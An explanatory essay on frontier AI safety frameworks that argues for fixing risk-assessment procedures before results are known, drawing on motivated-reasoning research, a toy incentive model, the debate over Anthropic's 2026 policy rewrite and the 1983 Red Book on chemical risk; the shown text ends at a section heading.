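# Keeping risk estimates separate from safeguard choices in frontier AI safety frameworks

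## The proposal and the steps it would separate

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do about them. It covers a few extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or the automation of AI research itself. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commit to adopting one.

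The idea dates from September 2023, when METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* proposed that a developer say which capabilities its current protections can handle, and stop building or releasing models beyond that point until the protections are strong enough. Anthropic published the first framework the same month. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, stated it as a rule in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not.

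Under a frontier AI safety framework, the same company judges how dangerous its model is and decides what to do about it. Whether a model can help somebody build a weapon is a question of fact, though a hard one. The decision about how to respond also depends on cost, on competitors and on how much risk other people should have to bear. Under one proposal for reforming the frameworks, the developer would judge the danger by procedures it fixed in advance and use discretion only in deciding how to respond.

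### From threat model to release

Six steps lead from a worry about a model to a decision about its release.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Expert knowledge of how the harm could happen | A route to harm, and the abilities a model would need to open it |
| Evaluation | Those abilities, and the model | Test results |
| Threshold determination | Test results, and a capability threshold | A formal finding that the model has or has not crossed the threshold |
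| Choice of safeguards | The finding, the available measures and their costs | A set of safeguards |
| Residual risk | The safeguards, and attempts to defeat them | An estimate of the risk that remains |
| Risk acceptance | That estimate, and the benefits of release | A decision to proceed, delay or add safeguards |

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is much better at biology than its predecessors, and staff worry that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

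The company's biosecurity experts begin with the threat model, an account of who might do the harm and how. They settle on a small group with undergraduate science degrees, some money and no experience of handling pathogens. Such people can already find much of the theory in print. The experts judge that laboratory work stops them, because when a beginner's experiment fails, the beginner cannot tell why. They therefore worry about an AI model's ability to help with troubleshooting. If they had pictured a state programme of trained virologists, they would have worried far less about troubleshooting and more about the design of new agents.

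Next the company tries to measure the ability. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they produced a weapon. As the Carnegie primer points out, nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitute tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body, describes a range of them. Automated question sets need the fewest resources and take days. The most demanding tests are trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the dangerous task with and without the model. These need so many resources that developers cannot run one for every release.

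The company in the example pays for a trial with 120 volunteers. It gives half of them a search engine and the other half a search engine and the model. Eighteen of the 60 people without the model (30%) complete the laboratory protocol, compared with 30 of the 60 who have it (50%). The evaluators use a version of the model without refusal training, because a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of ability. This is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability during a test.

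The next step is the threshold determination, the formal finding that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The company's threshold is a model that "significantly" helps people with a basic technical background to make a biological weapon. (A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is also called a rule-out.) The measured difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points to about 37. Readers will disagree about whether this shows significant help, because the data are also compatible with almost none. If the company had written down beforehand that a measured difference of 15 points or more counts as crossing, the result would have settled that the model crossed the threshold.

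The company next chooses safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the risk. It could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a classifier (a second model that screens questions and answers), and check the identity of customers who work in biology. It could also tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, since anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training. These measures all have drawbacks. The classifier, for example, will slow the service and block some legitimate researchers. The company adopts all of these measures except the identity checks.

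Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. To estimate it, the company pays an outside team to attack the protected model for three weeks. The team finds one trick that gets partial answers, and engineers block it. The team concludes that a novice would be unlikely to succeed, though the harm would be enormous if one did. Under the *Code of Practice*, a developer estimates the probability and severity of a harm, and may express the result as a number, a grade such as "moderate", or a cell in a matrix.

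The last step is risk acceptance, which means deciding whether the residual risk is tolerable and work or release may proceed. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as the job of designated people who have the authority to stop a release and who take formal responsibility for the residual risk. In this example, the chief executive signs off after weighing the model's value to medical research against a small chance of catastrophe. She may also ask whether rival models already give novices the same help. If they do, the marginal risk (what her model adds) is smaller than the absolute risk (everything it poses), and people disagree about which of the two she should consider.

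Real assessments are messier than this. Under the *Code of Practice*, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable adds safeguards and restarts the assessment. Frameworks also differ in how much choice they leave the developer once a model crosses a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some list the safeguards each threshold requires, while others call for a second assessment of the overall risk after the developer has applied the safeguards it considers appropriate.

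### Where the line falls

The proposal is that threat modelling, evaluation and threshold determination follow rules the developer set in advance, and that discretion begins when the developer chooses safeguards.

For the evaluation and the finding, this means that the developer writes down the tests, scoring and decision rule before it knows the results. In the example these are the laboratory protocol, the definition of completing it, and the 15-point mark. A threat model is harder to govern by rule because nobody can write down in advance what experts will conclude. A developer can still fix which experts it consults, which kinds of attacker they must consider and when they may revise their account. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) offers a good test of whether a threshold is precise enough, which is whether several observers with the same information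 would agree on whether the model had met it. A threshold of "fifteen points or more in this trial" passes this test, but "significantly helps" does not.

Such rules still require judgment, because someone has to choose 15 points rather than 10 or 25. Under the proposal, people make that choice before they can know which number the model will exceed, although a developer who guesses the result correctly could still choose a lenient one.

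Discretion here means freedom to choose among options that the written rules leave open. An evaluator has more of it than an outsider might expect. She has to decide how many ways of prompting the model to try before she concludes that it can't do something, whether to drop a volunteer who misread the instructions, and whether to count a protocol that somebody almost finished. If four of the 30 successes in the model group were near-misses and she scores them as failures, the difference falls from 20 points to about 13 and the model falls below the threshold. Under the proposal, she would settle all this before the first volunteer arrived, though she would still need a great deal of skill to run the trial well.

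Under the proposal, an executive still decides which safeguards to pay for, whether to delay release, whether to start with a few trusted customers, and how much residual risk to accept. But she can't reopen the risk finding. If the finding is that the model has crossed the threshold, she may release it behind a classifier, but she may not decide on reflection that 20 points isn't significant.

The proposal departs from the 2023 idea, in which developers fix both the "if" and the "then" of a commitment. METR wanted developers to commit in advance to particular protections, and to pause if they could not provide them. The proposal keeps the "if" strict but gives developers discretion over the "then". One difficulty is that judging residual risk also means estimating risk, and this happens after developers have begun to use their discretion. The people who chose a safeguard, such as a classifier,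 may therefore end up judging how well it works.

The main reason for the proposal is that people who know the unwelcome consequences a finding would have are prone to motivated reasoning (weighing evidence to reach the conclusion they want, often without noticing), and fixed rules give them less room for it. The main reason against it is that AI model testing is still too immature for developers to say in useful detail, ahead of time, which tests would be decisive. Anthropic concedes this about its own thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

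### Four meanings of "separate"

The wish to keep estimates of risk apart from decisions about it is older than AI (regulators of toxic chemicals have argued over it for decades), and people who share the wish can have quite different arrangements in mind:

- Separation by rule: the developer fixes the procedures for the estimate in advance.
- Separation by time: the developer finishes the estimate before anyone takes up the question of safeguards.
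- Separation by person: the people who make the estimate are not the people who choose the safeguards.
- Separation by consequence: the finding triggers nothing automatically.

A framework can have any one of these without the other three.

In an example of separation by rule, the 15-point mark is in writing, but the executive who runs the trial is also the one whose budget will pay for the classifier. She negotiates its price while the volunteers are still in the laboratory, and the company must halt the release if the mark is crossed. The required halt is an automatic consequence, an action that a framework requires once the developer declares a threshold crossed. A framework can easily have both a fixed rule and an automatic consequence. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) defined one threshold as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks, and committed to pause training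 if a model's abilities were about to outpace the company's protections.

When only time separates the two steps, a committee with no written decision rule discusses the trial results, votes that the model has not crossed the threshold, and files its vote on Friday. The same committee considers safeguards on Monday. The steps are in the right order, but every member knew when voting which safeguards a different vote would have required.

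Most people probably first picture having different people estimate the risk and choose the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers already keep their assessment teams apart from the teams that build the models, and some also separate the assessors from the people who make the final decision. Those assessors may still have no fixed rule to follow, may exchange drafts with executives who are already planning the safeguards, and may know that a finding of danger will stop the release. The roles can also be less separate than an organisation chart suggests. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, in-house specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy.

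The remaining option is separation by consequence, in which a finding about risk doesn't oblige the company to take any particular action. A single group of executives can still estimate the risk and choose the safeguards in one meeting, with no test agreed beforehand. They have less reason to shade the finding because it no longer triggers a fixed response, but it may also change nothing. Anthropic moved partly in this direction in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that one of the company's justifications was the old policy's incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. The new policy removed much of the automatic link between findings and actions without putting a tighter rule in its place.

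The proposal requires separation by rule. This brings a little separation by time, since the rules must predate the results, but executives could still price classifiers while the trial runs. The proposal does not require different people for the two steps. It only partly separates risk estimates from their consequences. It excludes a framework that prescribes an exact package of safeguards for each threshold, because that would leave no discretion. But a developer could adopt the proposal and still commit to responding in some way when a threshold is crossed, or to holding the model back until it has responded.

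## How the cost of a finding presses on the finding

The case for fixing procedures in advance depends on the claim that people judge a question of fact differently when one of the answers would be bad for them. Psychologists have tested this claim for decades, mostly on students. There is much less evidence from inside AI companies, and the most direct is one insider's account.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

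Ziva Kunda, a social psychologist, gave the standard account of how motives affect reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments. People who want to be accurate think for longer and consider more of the evidence, while people who want a particular conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that favour it. But Kunda argued that they accept the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that looks reasonable, and that having such a case makes them think they have been objective.

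Ambiguous evidence makes motivated reasoning easier. The result of the hypothetical biology trial was vague enough that a careful person could make a reasonable case for either finding.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed one way this happens in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told students about a made-up enzyme deficiency that supposedly raised the risk of pancreatic disease, and gave each student a paper strip to test their saliva. The strip was ordinary yellow paper and could not change colour. They told half the students that it would turn green if they had the deficiency and the other half that it would turn green if they were healthy, so the unchanged strip was bad news only for the second group. The students in that group waited longer before accepting that the test was over, and more of them tested themselves again.

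Nobody in this experiment lied. Checking surprising results is good practice, but checking only the unwelcome ones skews the findings. Suppose an evaluator tests a model for dangerous biology skills. She may accept a low score but respond to a high one by checking whether the questions leaked into the training data or the graders were too generous. Those checks are sensible, but if she checks only high scores, she will correct errors that overstate the danger and miss errors that understate it.

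People's judgments also depend on when they learn what they stand to gain. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each privately predicted what the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When the students learned their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Staff at an AI developer already know their employer's interests when they read test results, but they can partly make up for this by deciding beforehand how to interpret the results.

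Professional standards may not remove bias from published research. For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The difference remained after Barnes and Bero allowed for article quality and peer review. Money may have changed some of these authors' minds, and the industry may also have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Both could happen at an AI developer, which chooses and pays its evaluators.

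### Two bars

A small model helps to show where this pressure should be strongest. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a firm's new AI system has probability *p* of being dangerous. If the firm declares that the system has crossed a capability threshold, it must add safeguards, which remove the danger. The firm then loses 10, and customers lose another 10 because they have to wait. If the firm stays silent and the system is dangerous, society loses 1,000, of which the firm bears a tenth, or 100.

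The firm expects to lose 100*p* by staying silent and 10 by declaring, so on its own it would declare only when the probability *p* is above 0.10. Society expects to lose 1,000*p* if the firm stays silent and 20 if it declares, so society's threshold is 0.02. The firm has adopted society's threshold in its framework and must declare whenever its own estimate is 0.02 or more.

Now suppose an honest estimate would be 0.05. The firm would lose 10 by declaring, but expects to lose only 5 by staying silent. It can stay silent without breaking its own rules only by reporting an estimate below 0.02. If it does, society bears an expected loss of 50 and saves 20.

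| Honest estimate | Firm's expected loss from silence | Firm's gain from silence | How far the estimate must fall to allow silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9 | Not at all |
| 0.03 | 3 | 7 | Just over 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | Just over 0.03 |
| 0.09 | 9 | 1 | Just over 0.07 |
| 0.15 | 15 | −5 | The firm prefers to declare |

The firm is tempted to lower its estimate only when the estimate is between 0.02 and 0.10. Below 0.02, it can report honestly and stay silent, and above 0.10, it wants to declare out of self-interest. The temptation is strongest just above 0.02, where the firm gains most from silence and the estimate needs the smallest change. A well-meaning evaluator could move an estimate from 0.03 to 0.019 without noticing, by dropping one volunteer or reading one ambiguous answer generously. Real people don't do these calculations, but the model gives a rough idea of when they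 will most want to find less danger.

The proposed remedies work on different parts of the problem. A fixed procedure leaves both bars unchanged but makes the estimate harder to shade. Suppose that shading now costs the firm 6, because it would have to depart from a written protocol and explain why. The firm then gains from shading only when the honest estimate is between 0.02 and 0.04, rather than between 0.02 and 0.10.

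When the evidence supports a range of risk estimates, a default rule helps by requiring the firm to use the top of the range until it has evidence to exclude that figure. Without the rule, if honest evaluators could defend any figure from 0.01 to 0.08, the firm could report 0.01 without lying. The rule also makes the firm declare more often that it has reached a threshold, which gives it a stronger motive to argue for a narrower range.

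An outside assessor who bears none of the cost of safeguards has no such reason to prefer a low risk estimate, unless the firm chose the assessor and could choose a different one next time.

Removing the automatic consequence lets a firm with an honest estimate of 0.05 report that figure without being obliged to act on it. But the firm still uses its own threshold of 0.10 when it decides what to do, so it adds no safeguards and society still faces an expected loss of 50.

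Liability law or cheaper safeguards could also close the gap between the bars. If the law made the firm bear half of society's loss, the firm's own bar would fall to 10/500, or 0.02. If cheaper safeguards cut the firm's cost of declaring to 2, its bar would be 2/100, also 0.02. In both cases the firm would want to do what its framework requires. But if declaring cost the firm 60, it would prefer not to declare at any probability up to 0.60.

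### An account from inside Anthropic

Something like that last case seems to have happened at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its framework, led the February 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views, he wrote that the company's risk assessment had felt subject to "distortive pressures".

He had in mind two capability thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A model would reach CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could double the pace of AI progress from its 2018–2024 average.

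For AI R&D-5, Anthropic required at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model's weights. For CBRN-4, it expected to require the same security, along with stronger protections against misuse that it had not yet defined. It had specified how it would respond to missing safeguards only for the level below, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It would first try stopgap measures. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

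Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve security against states in the time available. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross these thresholds within two years. To be ready, the company would have had to pause development, perhaps for years, or restrict its models heavily enough to have a similar effect. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he thought it would have done the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He felt the same pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, which suggests that a strict rule for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed would still leave the estimate of safeguard strength open to that pressure.

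He then adds: "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

Karnofsky was well placed to notice the pressure, and his admission is awkward for his employer because it gives readers a reason to doubt findings made under the old policy. But he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and distorted risk assessment was one of his main arguments for it, so he might well remember the pressure as stronger than it was. He also says the calls were reasonable, but people who reason their way to a convenient conclusion usually think they have been fair. He gives no example of a test that somebody rescored or a finding that changed in drafting. The post is therefore good evidence that he felt pressure, but weak evidence, in either direction, about whether the pressure altered any finding. Outsiders would have to examine particular decisions to find out, such as the one on Claude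 Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff.

Karnofsky's account contains one comparison that fits the two-bar model. In May 2025 Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping novices make weapons was low, and it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which were demanding but achievable. The pressure he describes came with the next level, where the safeguards were out of reach. The comparison covers only one company and two levels, but it is what one would expect if the difficulty of the required safeguards influences the finding.

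### The grey zone, and the argument for removing the consequence

Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the consequences the finding would trigger. A reader could accept some premises of his argument and reject others.

He starts from the view that the required response was itself a mistake. He argues that a company pausing alone would not make the world safer, because some competitors close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. If he is wrong, then he felt pressure to avoid doing the right thing, which would be a reason to strengthen the commitment.

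Karnofsky and the others who designed these frameworks in 2023 hoped that a developer whose model reached a dangerous level could demonstrate the danger to governments. He now thinks that a developer will lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous, and he calls the period in between the "grey zone". His example is Anthropic's ASL-3 decision. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that paused during this period would bear the full burden of pausing, and he expects that most people would accuse it of raising a false alarm.

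The grey zone seems real, at least for biology, where trials are slow and their results are hard to interpret. But its existence doesn't determine how a developer should behave in it. One commenter on Karnofsky's post drew the opposite conclusion from his. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on its size, no company can know that it is acting safely, which looks like a reason for more caution.

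The most important premise for risk estimates is that it is easier to be candid about risk when the finding no longer triggers a consequence. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Karnofsky says that its writers only have to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Under the old policy, they would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were adequate.

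This is plausible, and the psychology supports it, but a frank report can hurt a company even if it triggers nothing automatically, because customers, regulators and employees will read it. Karnofsky wants outsiders to compare companies' reports and press for better ones. If they react strongly to bad news, companies will again be tempted to soften it, while a weak reaction would make candour easier but less effective. His remedy probably works best somewhere in between, where outsiders punish evasive reports more than alarming ones, though nobody has shown that they do.

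Finally, Karnofsky needs something to replace the threat of a pause as a reason to build safeguards. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it describes as ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky thinks the old commitments worked mostly because everybody in the company knew that its leaders had publicly declared a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. He credits this pressure with Anthropic's progress on filters that resist attempts to trick a model into helping with weapons, which required work from many teams with other priorities. Public goals could preserve much of that pressure, though he says he can't be confident that they will.

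### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a commitment in earlier versions not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also changed security against state-level attackers from a requirement at the upper thresholds to a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. Williams and Freund note that the company also dropped its promise to make an affirmative case, once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Some of the same analysis may still appear in Risk Reports.

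Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards. It also promises to delay development in two situations involving what it calls a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

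Some findings also still have consequences, though much milder ones. Suppose Anthropic concludes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small. It must then compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. These requirements give Anthropic a small incentive to avoid calling the risk "high".

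In the policy document, Anthropic defends the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful one pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is different from Karnofsky's complaint about distorted judgment.

In the two-bar model, this amounts to claiming that a declaration does not remove the whole danger. Suppose competitors would cause the same harm anyway in four cases out of five. Acting then prevents an expected loss of only 200*p* rather than 1,000*p*, and society's bar rises from 0.02 to 20/200, or 0.10, the same as the firm's own bar. In that case the old rule was too strict, and society loses nothing when the firm drops it. If competitors would not cause the harm and the honest estimate is 0.05, society loses 30 when the firm drops the rule (an expected loss of 50, minus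 the 20 it saves).

Much of the disagreement about version 3.0 is therefore about a forecast of what competitors would do. A developer has as much reason to skew that forecast as to skew an estimate of its own model's abilities, because "they would do it anyway" is just as convenient a conclusion.

Anthropic has revised the document four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains no unilateral commitment to the industry-wide recommendations.

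### The dispute over the change

Some critics replied that Anthropic had protected the risk estimate by making it matter less. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that the company had found it was under pressure to misrepresent risk and had decided to "simply remove the consequences". On this view, the commercial motive to play down danger would remain and grow as models improved, while Anthropic would be free to deploy very unsafe models.

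Karnofsky answered that the new policy does not commit Anthropic to proceeding whatever the risk. The company could still pause, and it would have to publicly explain any decision to go ahead with a high-risk model. He also doubts that the old commitment bound anybody. He does not believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy, and he expects that a company with little interest in safety would abandon its commitment when the time came. This is a fair point about the old commitment's value, but it doesn't restore the link between the risk estimate and the company's action. Williams and Freund think losing that link matters. Deploying a model in breach of a pause commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and they don't expect the same reaction to a report in which a company rates the risk unacceptably high and then justifies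 deployment.

Another commenter argued that Karnofsky was judging the commitment at the wrong moment. A credible promise to pause is meant to influence competitors before it has to be kept, much as a threat of retaliation is meant to deter an attack, so it will look pointless once a race is under way. Karnofsky denies that a promise would work this way today, because he thinks some competitors would welcome a pause by Anthropic, though he allows that this could change.

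A different objection is that motivated reasoning can affect the choice of rules as easily as the findings made under them. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross a threshold within two years, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirements in time, and the company changed the requirements. One would expect this from people who wanted to avoid a pause, whether or not they were right. One commenter complained that the discussion had ignored the money the company's leaders stood to make from a stock market listing.

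Karnofsky's replies only partly address this. He began arguing for the change in February 2025, well before any model forced a decision, and he thinks a revision at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal. He asks readers to judge the new policy on its merits instead of presuming that a company is wrong to loosen a commitment. He also denies that the pressure he described shows a failure of governance. He says it was psychological, like the pressure people feel to avoid admitting a mistake, and did not come from executives.

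That last reply supports using fixed procedures. If executives had been pressuring the evaluators, the company could have told the executives to stop. Pressure that people put on themselves is harder to forbid, and writing the decision rule before the results arrive is one of the few known ways to limit it. Karnofsky would presumably answer that nobody yet knows how to write such a rule for these thresholds.

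The most bitter part of the argument was about trust. One commenter said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and others said that people had chosen careers on that understanding. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The board could also amend the policy at any time. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier remarks the commenter quoted, replied that he had been describing what the policy said and had not promised that it would never change. The commenter answered that outsiders can learn little about when the company would pause from a commitment it can rewrite whenever it likes.

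Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and wishes the original policy had not given it. He thinks there is probably some truth in the complaints, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. The precedent of revising the policy may matter more for the future of these frameworks than the exact wording, because a developer that now announces a fixed procedure for estimating risk will have to explain why it won't revise that too.

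Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They see three options that Anthropic had. It could have honoured its pause commitment and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and later used the footnote, but this would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer more transparency in exchange. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

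Their reasoning about the footnote also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic can still defend a release by pointing to what competitors are doing, so it still has an incentive to call its own contribution small.

### Pressure to find more danger

Evaluators and companies can also have motives to find more danger. An evaluator who misses a real danger may be blamed for the rest of her career, while a false alarm that only delays a product will soon be forgotten. Staff who believe in a safeguard have a reason to want a finding that requires it. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's researchers prioritized filters against misuse largely because the framework created pressure to have them. A company might profit from calling its model dangerous, since this also advertises the model as powerful. Karnofsky's post describes pressure only towards finding less danger, so the evidence for motives to find more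 is mostly common sense.

In the two-bar model, an evaluator who bears none of the cost of declaring and fears blame for staying silent might report 0.03 when her honest estimate is 0.01. Society then spends 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10, for a net loss of 10. The net loss from understating a risk of 0.05 was 30. False reassurance is worse with these numbers, but the model leaves out Karnofsky's worry that people stop listening after a few false alarms.

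A developer can appear to overstate a risk when it is being deliberately cautious. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it had failed to show that its model was safe enough without them, but people who heard only about the decision could easily have thought it had found the model dangerous. A developer that strengthens safeguards by default when it can't show they are unnecessary therefore needs to report its actual risk estimate alongside the decision.

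Fixed procedures restrain an evaluator who wants a high risk estimate as much as one who wants a low estimate. Removing the automatic consequence of a high estimate reduces only the pressure to understate risk. It may make overstating risk easier, because a company that no longer has to pause can report a serious danger and release the model anyway.

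## The older debate: risk assessment and risk management in chemical regulation

The US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book, is the standard work in chemical regulation on separating estimates of risk from decisions about it. Congress ordered the study after years of disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Critics suspected that officials first decided whether to restrict a chemical and then produced an estimate of its danger to match that decision.

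The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, wanted a scientific body outside the regulatory agencies to estimate risks, and a bill in Congress proposed something similar. Risk estimates also began to matter more in court. As the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) recounts, the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit for benzene in 1980. Four justices concluded that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could regulate a chemical only if it found a significant risk.

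Congress wanted to know whether agencies should separate the people who estimate risks from the people who regulate them, whether one organisation should make the estimates for every agency, and whether all agencies could follow the same guidelines. The 14-member Red Book committee included academics, a chemical company employee and a member from the United Auto Workers union. It called the estimate "risk assessment" and the choice of a response "risk management". In a frontier safety framework, risk management corresponds to risk acceptance and the choice of safeguards.

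### A distinction without a separate organisation

In the Red Book's last chapter, *Recommendations*, the National Academies committee asked agencies to maintain a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management. If a chemical's economic importance influenced how assessors read the evidence, or even seemed to, outsiders would stop trusting both the estimate and the decision.

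The committee wanted an agency to write and publish a detailed risk assessment before deciding whether to regulate. Explaining each step in writing would make it harder for economic considerations to affect the result unnoticed. A panel of independent scientists would then review the assessment before the agency announced its plans, because agencies are less receptive to criticism afterwards. The panel would also review major decisions not to regulate, which might otherwise escape scrutiny.

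The panel's opinion would not bind the agency. The committee expected an important benefit before the panel even met, because assessors take more care when they know that eminent scientists will check their work. The head of the agency would appoint the panel, but agency employees could not serve on it, and no one could review a chemical in which they or their employer had a substantial interest.

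But the committee refused to recommend moving assessment to a separate organisation, because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. To estimate how much a new limit would reduce the risk, assessors must know which limits the agency is considering, and the agency may think of others as the work goes on. Regulators need to hear how good the evidence is and which assumptions the estimate depends on. A separate body might also deliver its reports late or in a form that regulators couldn't use, and the reorganisation would be disruptive.

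The committee looked at how several agencies worked and found no clear evidence that separating the staff reduced the influence of policy on the estimates. According to the National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the Red Book, OSHA had one office assess carcinogens and another draft the limits, but it had so few staff that some did both.

This is weak evidence against separation. The agencies differed in their laws, staff and history, and the National Academies committee admitted that predicting the effects of a reorganisation was a matter of judgment. The committee's better argument was that the basic problem was a lack of knowledge about the chemicals, which moving the assessors to a separate organisation would not fix.

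### Choosing a method before seeing the chemical

Assessors nearly always have to go beyond their data. The committee therefore recommended inference guidelines, which it defined in the National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* as written choices, made in advance, among the methods scientists could reasonably use to fill a gap in the evidence. The agency chooses a method once and applies it to a whole series of chemicals, so assessors don't have to choose again for each one.

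One large gap in the evidence concerns low doses. Toxicologists usually give rats or mice much higher doses than people encounter, because a small risk would not show up in a group of affordable size. As of 1983, the largest experiment on record had used 24,000 animals, and it was designed to measure only the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1%. Regulators often worry about much smaller risks, such as 1 in 100,000. Assessors therefore fit a curve to the results at high doses and extend it to low ones.

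The shape of the curve depends on an assumption about how cancer starts. In a one-hit model, a single damaging event can start a tumour. If such events occur at random, in proportion to the dose *d*, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−*ad*), where the assessor fits *a* to the data. At low doses this is close to *ad*, so halving the dose halves the risk. In a two-hit model, a tumour needs two events. The risk at low doses is close to (*bd*)²/2, where *b* is another fitted number, so halving the dose cuts the risk to a quarter.

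Suppose that 10% of rats develop tumours at a dose of 1 unit. Both models fit this result exactly if *a* is about 0.105 and *b* is about 0.532. But at a thousandth of the dose, the one-hit model gives a risk of about 1 in 9,500 and the two-hit model about 1 in 7 million. No laboratory could test enough rats to tell which model is right at that dose.

The same problem can arise with real data. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, gives results from a 1981 study that used three models to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. Nitrosamines are a family of compounds that includes many carcinogens.

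| Model | Estimated dose (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| One-hit | 0.03 |
| Multistage | 0.04 |
| Multihit | 2.7 |

The multistage model treats cancer as a series of changes, but at low doses it is often similar to the one-hit model, so their estimates are close. The multihit estimate is 90 times the one-hit estimate.

A regulator might tolerate a risk of one in a million and find that people are exposed to 0.3 parts per billion. If we ignore the further problem of converting from rats to people, that exposure is ten times the tolerable dose under the one-hit model and a ninth of it under the multihit model. An official who wanted to avoid a fight with manufacturers could choose the multihit model without falsifying anything.

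### Why the estimate is partly policy

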